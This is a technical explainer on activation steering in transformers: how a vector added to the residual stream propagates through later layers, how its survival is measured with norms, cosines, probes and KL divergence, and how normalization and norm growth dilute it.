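# How much of an added steering vector survives through the later layers of a transformer

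## How an added vector travels through a transformer

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. The method adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state at a chosen layer, and the later layers compute from the altered state. Researchers have used it to push models towards or away from refusing requests, flattering the user and producing toxic text. How much of the added vector reaches the output depends on what the later layers do with it.

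### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part and an MLP part (multi-layer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network). The attention part moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then uses those weights to mix information from their vectors. The MLP part then processes each token's vector separately.

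Each of the two parts adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing that vector. A skip connection carries the old vector past the computation so that the addition can happen. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from the stream through one linear map and writes back to it through another. Each token has its own stream, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones.

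In most modern models, attention and the MLP each receive a normalized copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size, while the stream itself is left unscaled. After the last block, the model normalizes the stream itself and multiplies the result by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, which are raw scores for each possible next token. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

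### What people add, and where

A steering vector is a fixed direction $v$. Steering replaces the residual stream $h$ at the injection layer with $h + \alpha v$, where the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength. There are four common sources for $v$:

- A difference-in-means vector is the average activation over one set of texts minus the average over a contrasting set; Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, used 500 generated responses on each side.
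- A probe vector is the weight vector of a linear classifier or regressor that someone has trained to read a concept from the activations.
- A sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active features, supplies one decoder direction per feature, and any of these can serve as $v$.
- Gradient descent can also find $v$ directly, by treating it as a trainable parameter, as in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which studies vectors trained to improve reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

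Only the last of these methods takes the later layers into account, because the gradient has to flow back through them. The other three start from the activations at one layer and don't guarantee that later layers will respond to the resulting vector.

A vector's effect also depends on where in the block it is added. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares interventions on the MLP's input, on its output, and on the stream after the whole block. A vector added only to the MLP's input doesn't enter the skip path, so it can act only through the MLP. A fixed vector has the same effect at the other two sites, because the skip path, the MLP's output and the vector are summed, and the order of addition doesn't matter. The paper distinguishes these two sites because its trained interventions depend on the activation they act on. The algebra below assumes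 that the vector is added to the residual stream at the output of block $\ell$.

Researchers also differ in which tokens they steer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add the same vector at every position of the prompt. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, intervene at every layer but only on the final token. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding vectors at three layers and all positions, at each step of generation.

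### The recursion

Write $h_k$ for the residual stream after block $k$, and $F_k$ for everything that block $k$ adds to it, attention and MLP together, normalization included. The unsteered model follows

$$h_k = h_{k-1} + F_k(h_{k-1}).$$

The steered model follows the same rule but starts from $h_\ell + \alpha v$. Let $\delta_k$ be the induced shift, that is, the steered stream minus the unsteered one after block $k$. Subtracting one run from the other gives $\delta_\ell = \alpha v$ at the injection layer and, from there on,

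$$\delta_k = \delta_{k-1} + \big[F_k(h_{k-1} + \delta_{k-1}) - F_k(h_{k-1})\big].$$

So the shift after a block equals the shift before it plus the change in the block's output. Applying the rule over and over up to the last block, $L$, gives

$$\delta_L = \alpha v + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \big[F_k(h_{k-1} + \delta_{k-1}) - F_k(h_{k-1})\big].$$

The first term is the original component, an exact copy of the added vector. The sum is the response, which is the total change in what the later blocks write because of the vector. The derivation so far uses no approximation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues unroll the same recursion and write the final stream as $h_\ell + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$, but their $R(\alpha)$ adds up the whole output of the steered blocks, including what those blocks would have written without the vector. The response as defined here is $R(\alpha) - R(0)$.

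Suppose the added vector $v$ has length 10, and the later blocks together change their outputs by 3 units against $v$ and 4 units at right angles to it. The final shift then has 7 units along $v$ and 4 across, so its length is about 8.1 and it points about 30 degrees away from $v$. The original component is still 10 units long, but only as a matter of accounting. The model has a single stream, and a later block that reads the 7 units cannot separate them into the 10 that someone added and the 3 that another block removed.

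### What can make the vector fade

Skip connections carry the added vector $\alpha v$ forward unchanged, so it remains a term in the residual stream's sum at every later layer, whatever the blocks add. Elhage and colleagues state the general principle that information added to the stream persists unless another layer actively deletes it.

Deletion means writing something that points the other way. If block $k$ changes its output by $c$, the squared length of the shift becomes

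$$\|\delta_{k-1} + c\|^2 = \|\delta_{k-1}\|^2 + \|c\|^2 + 2\,\delta_{k-1}\cdot c.$$

The shift gets shorter only if the last term is negative and larger in size than the middle one. A block that reacts at right angles to the shift makes it longer. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, give the same expansion for very small disturbances, and they also followed finite ones through DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, starting from random changes around a single token's embedding. The disturbance grew quickly over the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank over the last layers. By the recursion, that late shrinking has to come from blocks whose outputs changed against the shift. (Random directions at the input are not steering vectors, so the profile shows what can happen to a shift and says little about any particular $v$.)

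Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components routinely delete information from the residual stream. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they write the negative of what they read. Some attention heads appear to do the same for the current token. The researchers suggested that these components play a "memory management" role by clearing dimensions of the stream for reuse. This was their interpretation of the weights, and they noted that the deletion might happen only on some inputs.

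A vector can also lose influence when no later block cancels it. It can be diluted, because the stream usually grows as blocks add to it and the model normalizes before it computes logits, so a shift of constant length has less effect in a longer stream. The vector can also survive intact and have no effect on the text, if no later head or neuron has input weights that respond to $v$ and the unembedding does not respond to it either. Conversely, if a late block cancels the original component, a large response to the vector in other blocks could still carry its effect.

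The rule about skip connections depends on the architecture. Some recent models replace the single stream with several parallel ones and mix them between layers through learned matrices, a design called hyper-connections. DeepSeek-AI's *mHC* (2025) reports that unconstrained mixing compromises the identity mapping, the property that keeps $\alpha v$ intact, and restores it with a constraint. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), the constrained mixing matrix has no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns sums to one. A vector added equally to all the streams therefore passes through the mixing unchanged, while a vector added to one stream spreads over the others with its total preserved. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model from this August that uses a modified form of the constrained design. *Ablate and Rescue* also warns that most interpretability methods assume a single stream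 and do not transfer directly, so measurements on ordinary transformers may not carry over to these models.

### How the shift reaches other tokens

The recursion above follows one token, but $F_k$ also depends on the streams of earlier tokens, because attention takes them as input. Jaca and colleagues split the change in attention's output after a shift into two terms. The mixing term holds the attention weights fixed and accounts for the shift in the contents they combine. The routing term accounts for changes in the weights themselves, which make the token draw on different positions.

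If the same $v$ is present at every position, the mixing term simplifies. A token's attention weights sum to one, so a weighted mix of identical copies of $v$ is $v$, and each head writes the same transformed copy of it wherever the head attends (ignoring slight differences in how normalization scales each token). *Small Vectors, Big Effects* uses this to analyze the penultimate layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With queries and keys unaffected, attention contributes a fixed vector, so one can skip attention and add that vector just before the MLP. A vector trained directly at that point reached a mean accuracy of 38.8, which matched steering before attention.

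When only one token is steered, the residual streams of later tokens don't contain the original vector. The entire shift in those streams is the model's response to it, which attention carries over from the steered position. The same is true of generated tokens when every prompt token is steered but no generated token is.

### The first-order version

For a small shift, one can replace the change in a block's output with a linear estimate, $J_k\,\delta_{k-1}$. Here $J_k$ is the block's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output coordinate with respect to each input coordinate, taken at the unsteered stream. The recursion then becomes a product:

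$$\delta_L \approx (I + J_L)(I + J_{L-1})\cdots(I + J_{\ell+1})\,\alpha v.$$

The identity matrix $I$ in each factor is the skip connection. Multiplied out, the product is a sum over paths:

$$\delta_L \approx \alpha v + \sum_k J_k\,\alpha v + \sum_{k>j} J_k J_j\,\alpha v + \dots$$

The leading term is the original component, which bypasses every block. A term with one Jacobian is the change in block $k$'s output caused by the added vector, and a term with two is the change in block $k$'s output caused by block $j$'s response to that vector. Each term corresponds to one path through the later layers, so with twenty blocks remaining there are about a million terms, and only the leading one passes through no block. When attention carries the shift between tokens, the Jacobians must cover all the affected positions jointly.

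The product alone is not enough to tell whether a vector will grow or fade. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for an audio generator in *AG-REPA* and note that it may amplify, preserve or attenuate a disturbance, depending on how the factors line up. Measurements of single factors are not enough to tell either. Jaca and colleagues found that in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the MLP's Jacobian stretches its most sensitive direction at every layer and, outside the first few layers, expands a randomly oriented disturbance on average. But they measured this at the MLP's own input, after normalization has already scaled the disturbance, and a stretched output can still point along the shift, perpendicular to it or against it.

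The linear estimate works well for very small shifts. Jaca and colleagues varied the size of their initial disturbance and found that its size in the middle layers grew as the starting size to the power of 0.993 ± 0.007, where exact proportionality would give 1. For the smallest disturbances, rounding error in 16-bit arithmetic obscured the effect. A steering vector has to be much larger than these disturbances to push text in a chosen direction, so the result shows that a linear regime exists but not that ordinary steering falls within it.

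For the gated MLPs in models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, Adila and colleagues show that the error of the linear estimate is of the order of the shift's size squared. Doubling $\alpha$ therefore doubles the predicted change and roughly quadruples the error. Skifstad and colleagues assume a similar quadratic bound for each transformer block and add up the errors over depth. Each block's error passes through all the later blocks, which add their own, so the estimate can be good across one block and still be poor across twenty.

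A Jacobian also depends on the input at which it is computed. Skifstad and colleagues compared the dominant output directions of 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in between. For prompts about a single concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. They judged this close enough to reuse one set of Jacobians across prompts, with a feedback controller to correct the errors. Plain steering has no such correction, and people often apply it in the middle layers, where the Jacobians agree least.

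The linear approximation fails when the steering coefficient $\alpha$ is large enough. Under that approximation, the response grows in proportion to $\alpha$ without limit, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that normalization in a real transformer keeps the response bounded however large $\alpha$ becomes.

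## Ways to measure how much of the vector survives

The induced shift $\delta_k$ has as many coordinates as the residual stream, so any single number for its survival leaves out most of the information in it. Researchers use several measures, which can lead to different conclusions about the same shift. Some compare the shift with the added vector, some compare it with the surrounding stream, and others measure its effect on a probe or on the output.

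### Length, direction and projection

The norm ratio compares lengths:

$$\text{norm ratio} = \frac{\|\delta_k\|}{\|\alpha v\|}.$$

It starts at 1 and measures whether the disturbance has grown or shrunk since the injection layer, whatever its direction. The cosine compares directions and ignores lengths:

$$\cos(\delta_k, \alpha v) = \frac{\delta_k\cdot \alpha v}{\|\delta_k\|\,\|\alpha v\|}.$$

It is 1 if the shift still points along the added vector, 0 if the two are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The projection coefficient measures how much of the vector remains along its own direction:

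$$c_k = \frac{\delta_k\cdot \alpha v}{\|\alpha v\|^2}.$$

It equals the norm ratio multiplied by the cosine.

If we add the vector $(4, 0)$ to a two-dimensional stream and the later blocks respond with $(-3, 4)$, the total shift is $(1, 4)$. Its length is about 4.12, so the norm ratio is 1.03. The cosine is 0.24 and the projection coefficient is 4/16, or 0.25. By the norm ratio the vector has survived in full, but by the projection coefficient only a quarter of it has. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the blocks removed three of the four original units and added four new ones at right angles, which the norm ratio also counts.

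The original component always contributes 1 to the projection coefficient, so the response contributes the remaining $c_k - 1$, which is −0.75 here. A negative value means that the later blocks together reduced the projection along the vector. It doesn't show which blocks were responsible, and it can't distinguish one block that removes three units from two blocks where one removes five and the other restores two.

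Lengths are also harder to interpret when an experiment intervenes at several layers. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) start from changes of equal length and track their size by layer, but they intervene at every layer from 8 to 15. Growth over those layers therefore combines the blocks' effect on earlier changes with the newly added changes.

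How large a cosine must be to stand out from chance depends on the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.016 for a stream of 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.24 would be far above chance there, but within the range expected by chance in the two-dimensional example. But real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so two unrelated shifts can both lie partly along the same few directions and have a higher cosine than this formula suggests.

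Some studies take the cosine with a direction other than the added vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, use the average final-layer shift over many concepts, and *Small Vectors, Big Effects* uses the steering vector trained at each later layer. If the first cosine rises, the shifts are approaching a common direction, which may not resemble any of the added vectors. If the second is low, the two vectors may still produce the same behaviour, as orthogonal vectors sometimes can.

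Fonseca Rivera and Africa also predict the final-layer shift from the added vector $v$, with either a single scaling factor, $\beta v$, or an affine map, $Av + b$, which can rotate the vector as well as stretch it. They score both predictions by their cosine with the real shift. Multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its cosine with anything, so the score of the scaling-only fit is the average cosine between the added vector and its shift. The affine map can also benefit from its offset $b$, which is the same for every concept. If all the shifts share a common direction, $b$ alone could account for much of the score, and fitting only $b$ would show how much.

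### Size relative to the stream

Dilution calls for a different denominator:

$$r_k = \frac{\|\delta_k\|}{\|h_k\|}.$$

The ratio $r_k$ measures the size of the shift relative to the stream. If the shift keeps a length of 4 while the stream's length grows from 20 to 200, the norm ratio stays at 1 but $r_k$ falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Later blocks read a normalized copy of the stream, so $r_k$ is usually the better guide to what they receive.

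At the injection layer, the same ratio makes steering strengths comparable between models. A reported $\alpha$ means little without the lengths of $v$ and of the stream. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) calls the ratio the perturbation ratio and divides by the mean length of the stream. It used unit-length directions with a coefficient of 60 in a Qwen model and 2 in a Llama model, and both gave a ratio of about 0.14. The Qwen model ran with 4-bit weights and had a stream about 430 units long at layer 10, against about 50 in 16-bit models. The paper attributes the difference to the 4-bit format, which is surprising because compressed weights are meant to approximate the originals. Dividing by the stream's length corrects for the difference whatever its cause.

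*One Model, Many Minds* (2026) measures the angle between the steered and unsteered streams instead. If the shift is at right angles to the unsteered stream, the tangent of this angle is $r_k$, so a ratio of 0.2 corresponds to about 11 degrees. A shift along the stream lengthens it without turning it, so the angle stays at zero. This matters little in models with RMSNorm, a common normalization that divides the stream by its root-mean-square size, because the division removes the change in length. Neither the ratio nor the angle measures whether the shift still resembles $v$.

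### Agreement across tokens

When an experimenter adds the same vector at every token, all the tokens start with the same shift. The shifts then drift apart, because each block responds to a different context. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* measures how far this has gone by comparing each token's shift with the mean shift $\bar\delta_k$ over a dataset:

$$A_k = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos(\delta_k(x), \bar\delta_k)\big].$$

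A value near 1 means that the shifts at layer $k$ still point in nearly the same direction. If their lengths are also similar, a fixed vector added at that layer could roughly replace the earlier one. The value doesn't measure how closely the shifts resemble $v$. If the blocks turned every token's shift by 90 degrees in the same direction, agreement would stay at 1 while the cosine with $v$ fell to 0.

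Comparing each token's shift with the mean shift also gives higher cosines than comparing the tokens' shifts with each other. If each shift has a cosine of 0.3 with the mean and the remaining parts are unrelated, the shifts of two tokens have a cosine of only about 0.09.

### What a probe reads

A probe $\phi_k$ estimates some concept from the stream at layer $k$. Applying it to both runs gives

$$\Delta\phi_k = \phi_k(h_k + \delta_k) - \phi_k(h_k),$$

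which measures whether the concept still has its steered value, as far as that probe can decode it. *Stories in Space* (2026) takes such readings layer by layer for emotions and genres in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, do so for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Their probes estimate how much of the text the model has filled in so far.

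For a linear probe with weights $w_k$, the reading changes by $w_k\cdot\delta_k$, which can be zero even when the shift $\delta_k$ is large. Suppose a probe in the two-dimensional example has weights $(4, -1)$. The added vector $(4, 0)$ raises its reading by 16, but the later shift $(1, 4)$ changes the reading by $4 - 4 = 0$ from its unsteered value. That shift is slightly longer than the added vector and still contains a quarter of it. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe responds to one direction and misses any part of the shift in the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to that direction.

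A probe reading that returns to normal is good evidence that the concept, in the form the probe learned from ordinary text, no longer differs between the steered and unsteered runs. It is only weak evidence that the intervention's effect has disappeared, because later blocks may have moved that effect into directions the probe did not learn to use. Also measuring the length of the shift or the change in the output would help to show whether the effect has disappeared or only moved.

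Rulli and colleagues average the change over tokens before taking its absolute value, so a rise at some tokens offsets a fall at others. Their probes are small neural networks with outputs between 0 and 1, and when an output is near 0 or 1, a large shift in the probe's input may change it only slightly.

Among steering vectors of a given length, a linear probe's own weight vector changes that probe's reading the most. A fair comparison between this vector and a difference-in-means vector, using the same probe, would therefore express the change in the reading at each later layer as a fraction of that vector's initial change.

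### Subtracting the vector later

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, use a test that intervenes twice. They add the vector at its usual layer and subtract the same vector at a later layer $m$, leaving in place everything that the blocks in between wrote because of it. The stream at layer $m$ then differs from the unsteered one only by the response so far. If $Y$ is some measure of the output, the share of the effect left is

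$$\frac{Y(h_m + \delta_m - \alpha v) - Y(h_m)}{Y(h_m + \delta_m) - Y(h_m)}.$$

This measures how much of the steering effect the response can produce without the original component. A share near 1 at an early layer would mean that the model had quickly converted the vector into other changes in its activations that can produce nearly all of the effect on their own.

A share near 0 is harder to interpret. In the example, subtracting $(4, 0)$ from the shift $(1, 4)$ leaves $(-3, 4)$, which has length 5. The blocks had already cancelled three quarters of the vector, so the subtraction overshoots and pushes the stream three units the other way. If the effect on the output then disappears, that push might be the cause. Subtracting only the remaining quarter, $(1, 0)$, would avoid the problem, but it would answer the slightly different question of whether the model needs what is left along $v$.

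Subtracting the vector at a late layer can also leave the effect intact simply because the model has already written its answer into the residual stream. Shih and colleagues ran matched comparison directions alongside their steering vectors to check whether the surviving effect was specific to the task. They also point out that if the effect disappears after the subtraction, this shows that it still depended on the added vector, but not how later layers use the vector.

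Fonseca Rivera and Africa do roughly the reverse. They predict the shift a vector would cause at a late layer and inject the predicted shift there, skipping the blocks between. This tests whether the predicted shift is enough to produce the effect. For comparison, they also inject the raw vector at the same layer.

### Logits and probabilities

At the output, one can compare the two sets of logits directly or compare the probabilities they produce. The usual choice for probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

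$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\tilde p) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{\tilde p_t},$$

where $p$ is the unsteered distribution over next tokens and $\tilde p$ the steered one. It is zero when they match and grows as they separate. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, use it in this form, as do Rulli and colleagues. KL measures how much the predictions changed, but a successful intervention and a garbled one can score the same.

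Shih and colleagues measure the log-probability of a target answer minus that of an alternative. They divide the gain in this margin from steering by the gain from a reference intervention, which copies activations from a correct prompt into the selected layer and every later layer. A score of 1 means that steering raised the margin as much as the reference did, and scores can exceed 1. The sign of the change shows whether steering moved the margin in the intended direction, but the margin covers only two answers.

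KL also has a misleading shape. For small changes $\Delta y$ in the logits, it is approximately half their variance, with each token weighted by its unsteered probability:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{t\sim p}(\Delta y_t).$$

Doubling a small change in the logits quadruples the KL. With two equally likely tokens, moving their logits apart by 0.2 gives a KL of 0.005, and moving them apart by 0.4 gives 0.020. A plot of KL against steering strength therefore starts almost flat even if no layer dampens the vector, so a flat start is poor evidence for an activation plateau, a region in which changes have little downstream effect. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, saw a step-like KL curve even when they changed the stream linearly just before the unembedding, with no blocks left to dampen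 the change. They preferred to measure the distance $\|\delta_k\|$ after the last block. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measure the same distance one layer earlier, because the last layer behaves atypically, and repeat the analysis with cosine distance and KL.

A shift can reach the last layer at full length and still hardly change the logits. If every row of the unembedding were a multiple of $(4, -1)$, the shift $(1, 4)$ would change no logit, for the same reason it didn't move the probe (ignoring normalization). For a real unembedding, a singular value decomposition ranks the stream's directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) explains that a unit change along one of these directions moves the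 logits by a distance equal to its singular value. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that in GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the singular values drop close to zero at around the 755th, so the last dozen or so directions form what the paper calls an effective null space. A shift that adds the same amount to every logit also leaves the output probabilities unchanged, because the softmax cancels it.

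Because of the final normalization, even a shift entirely in the null space can change the probabilities. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a null-space shift of length 10 is added at right angles to it. The new length is 14.1, so normalization shrinks the rest of the stream to 71 per cent of its former size. Apart from any fixed biases, every logit shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of tokens stays the same while the probabilities become more even. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes neurons that regulate confidence in this way, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) traces changes in the spread of the output to null-space directions. A null-space shift leaves the probabilities nearly unchanged only if it is short compared with the stream. KL would detect the flattening, but recording only the most likely token would not.

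### Control vectors

These numbers mean little without a control, because almost any sufficiently long vector will disturb a model. The control is another vector of equal norm, added at the same layer and tokens and measured the same way. If random vectors also keep a projection coefficient of 0.25, that value reflects how the network treats disturbances in general rather than anything specific to $v$.

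The simplest control is a vector of the same length in a uniformly random direction, which tests whether length alone explains the result. But a random vector is spread evenly over all the dimensions of the residual stream, including the many along which real activations barely vary. A steering vector built from real activations isn't spread this way, so it may outperform the control merely because it points where the model's activations normally vary.

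A stricter control takes this into account. One estimates the covariance matrix $C$ of real activations at the layer, draws $a$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $C$, and rescales it:

$$a' = \|\alpha v\|\,\frac{a}{\|a\|}.$$

Rulli and colleagues use this version. If a steering vector outperforms it, the effect must come from more than the vector's length and the general spread of the activations.

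Real activations also cluster in ways that a normal distribution does not reproduce, so the third control uses the activations themselves. Lee and Heimersheim subtract one randomly chosen activation from another. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim average 30 such differences. They consider this their most stringent baseline because it is built the same way as a difference-in-means vector, except that the paired texts share no concept. However, a mean of many random differences tends towards a normal distribution with the same covariance, so this control may be close to the second one. Even with single pairs, Lee and Heimersheim found little difference between the second and third controls in GPT-2 small.

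The choice of which activations to subtract affects how fair a control direction is. Earlier work moved the current activation $x$ towards another activation, $x'$, along the direction $x' - x$. That direction contains $-x$, so the intervention erases part of what the model was already representing. Lee and Heimersheim found that such directions changed GPT-2's output more on average than differences between two unrelated activations. This makes them an unfairly demanding control for a vector that is simply added.

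Shih and colleagues also use the steering vector for another task, rescaled to the same length, as a control. A comparison with a random vector can show that structure matters, but researchers need to compare the steering vector with other structured vectors to show that the effect is specific to it.

Matching the norms of two added vectors makes them equal only at the injection layer. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that their matched changes have different lengths in later layers, and that this accounts for part of the difference in their effect on the output. This divergence is part of the result when measuring how later layers treat $v$, but testing whether the unembedding responds more strongly to one final direction than to another requires matching the lengths again at the last layer. Two added vectors of equal norm can also change the length of the stream itself by different amounts,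 depending on the component of each along the stream. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoid this by rotating the activation towards each direction while holding its length fixed, and they express the strength of the intervention as an angle.

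## Normalization, growing activations and the choice of injection layer

Each block reads a normalized copy of the residual stream, so the shift from a steering vector becomes diluted when the stream grows faster than the shift does. The amount of dilution depends on the model and the injection layer.

### The Jacobian of the normalization

RMSNorm divides the stream $h$ by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma$. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

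$$n(h) = \sqrt{d}\;\gamma\odot\frac{h}{\|h\|},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\odot$ means coordinate by coordinate. Differentiating gives

$$J_n = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|h\|}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\left(I - \frac{hh^\top}{\|h\|^2}\right).$$

The bracket removes the part of a small change that is parallel to the stream, because lengthening $h$ does not change its direction. The factor in front multiplies the rest by $\sqrt{d}$ and divides it by the stream's length. With 4,096 dimensions, $\sqrt{d}$ is 64. Leaving the gain aside, a small perpendicular change enters a block at 0.64 of its length if the stream is 100 units long, and at 0.16 if it is 400. Dividing by the stream's length is one way normalization can offset the expansion that Jaca and colleagues found in attention and the MLP.

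For a shift of any size, the angle through which the stream turns is given by

$$\tan\theta = \frac{\|\delta_\perp\|}{\|h\| + \delta_\parallel},$$

where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of the shift perpendicular to the stream and $\delta_\parallel$ is the signed length of the part along it. A shift of 20 units at right angles to a stream of 100 turns it by 11.3 degrees. If the stream grows to 400 and the shift doesn't grow, the angle falls to 2.9 degrees. A further 20 units along the stream would weaken the perpendicular shift: in a stream lengthened to 120, it gives 9.5 degrees instead of 11.3.

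Each block normalizes its own copy of the residual stream without changing the stream itself, so the division does not compound from block to block. A block twenty layers after the injection divides the original component once, by the length of the stream at that point.

*LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) examined 16 pretrained language models and found that the learned gain $\gamma$ grows with depth, most clearly in the normalization before the MLP. In LLaMA-2 7B, about 99 per cent of the dimensions follow nearly the same rising curve. A larger gain partly offsets the division by the stream's growing norm, but it enlarges the rest of the stream as much as the shift, so the shift's share stays the same. A steering vector concentrated in the other 1 per cent of dimensions could gain or lose share from one layer to the next.

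### How fast the stream grows

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran dozens of prompts through GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. From layer 5 to layer 41, the stream's length grew by about 4.5 per cent per layer, which compounds to nearly a factor of five. Over those layers, a shift of constant length would shrink to about a fifth of its initial size relative to the stream. Most of the other models they plotted also showed exponential growth over many layers, but the length fell in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

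More recent papers also find that the residual stream's norm grows with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports an exponential trend that was consistent across the models it examined. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026), which studies GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base, also notes this growth.

Srivastava and Kanan report much more growth than the factor of five in GPT2-XL, often several orders of magnitude between the input embeddings and the final layers. The choice of layers probably explains part of the gap, since measuring from the small input embeddings includes the steepest growth. The choice of tokens also matters, because the first token of a prompt can have an enormous norm. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports a peak of 310 times the ordinary level at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, and 11 times at layer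 7 of Gemma-3-12b. One token of norm 310 among 99 tokens of norm 1 raises the average to about 4.1. Heimersheim and Turner left the first token out of their averages, and estimates of dilution for ordinary tokens should also exclude it.

### Why growth doesn't always dilute a shift

The algebra for the length of a shift also applies to the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the stream gets longer unless the blocks systematically write against it. To lengthen the stream by 4.5 per cent, an output has to be 30 per cent as long as the stream if it is at right angles to it, but only 4.5 per cent as long if it points in the same direction. Heimersheim and Turner found that outputs unrelated to the stream would have produced far less growth than they saw in GPT2-XL, so that model's blocks must write partly along the stream.

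How much a growing stream dilutes the shift depends on what the blocks add. Suppose a block adds a scaled copy of its normalized input, $f = c\,h/\|h\|$. The sum still points along $h$ in both the steered and unsteered runs, so the angle between the runs stays the same, and the shift grows in step with the stream without being diluted. If the block instead adds a vector unrelated to the shift, the stream grows while the shift stays the same size, so the shift is diluted. These cases can look the same in a plot of norms by layer, so the growth factors above estimate dilution only for the original component, or for a shift that the blocks neither enlarge nor reduce.

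A second reason why growth need not weaken the response is that later blocks can also write longer outputs. Heimersheim and Turner traced much of the growth in GPT2-XL to the weights themselves. The attention weights that write to the stream grow with depth at about the same rate as attention's outputs, and MLPs in layers 30 to 43 write longer outputs even when the input is random noise of fixed size. Suppose a block's output is always 30 per cent as long as the stream and changes by the same fraction as its input. If the stream is 100 units long, a shift of 20 units changes the 30-unit output by a fifth, or 6 units. If the stream is 400 units long, the same shift changes the 120-unit output by a twentieth, which is again 6 units. Real blocks are less regular, but the example shows why diluting the shift in a block's input doesn't by itself make the block's response small in absolute terms.

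It is less clear why models grow their residual streams. Heimersheim and Turner's favoured guess is that normalization makes it hard to delete information. To delete a vector, a block has to add its negative at the right length, but the block reads a normalized copy of the stream, which doesn't contain the stream's original length. It is easier to write new information a few per cent larger than the old, which then fades by comparison. If they are right, steering vectors should fade mainly because the rest of the stream grows, and only rarely because later blocks cancel them.

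Later evidence weakens the argument. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and found that the residual stream's norm varies little within a layer. A block could therefore learn the typical norm and write a cancelling vector of roughly the right size, with errors mainly on tokens whose norms are unusually large or small. Heimersheim and Turner themselves suggested a similar explanation for the EleutherAI models whose norms fall.

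### What changes with the injection layer

Suppose the residual stream has length 100 at layer 10 and length 400 from layer 25 to the end. A steering vector of length 20 is 20 per cent of the stream's length if added at layer 10 and 5 per cent if added at layer 25. In both cases, its original component is 5 per cent of the stream's length at the last layer. Injecting a vector of fixed length earlier therefore doesn't reduce the original component's relative size at the last layer, and the blocks between layers 10 and 25 receive it at a larger relative size.

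The comparison reverses if the experimenter sets the vector's length to 20 per cent of the stream's at the injection layer. A vector added at layer 10 still has length 20 and ends at 5 per cent of the stream, while one added at layer 25 has length 80 and ends at 20 per cent. Early vectors end up smaller only when vectors are scaled in proportion to the stream.

The injection layer also determines how many later blocks can amplify, rotate or counteract the shift. The more layers a small change crosses, the more sharply it tends to be absorbed, and in diffusion language models the later layers partly correct early injections. But a behaviour that takes several steps of computation may need a vector added early enough to influence the first step.

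Token position also matters, because later layers may no longer attend to the steered token. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in LLaVA-Next 7B, a language model fine-tuned to accept images. They made 50 vectors, each the average activation for one class of image minus the average for another, and added them at the image tokens. A second language model rated how far the answers moved towards the new class and whether they were still coherent. Vectors of the same size had less effect when added at deeper layers.

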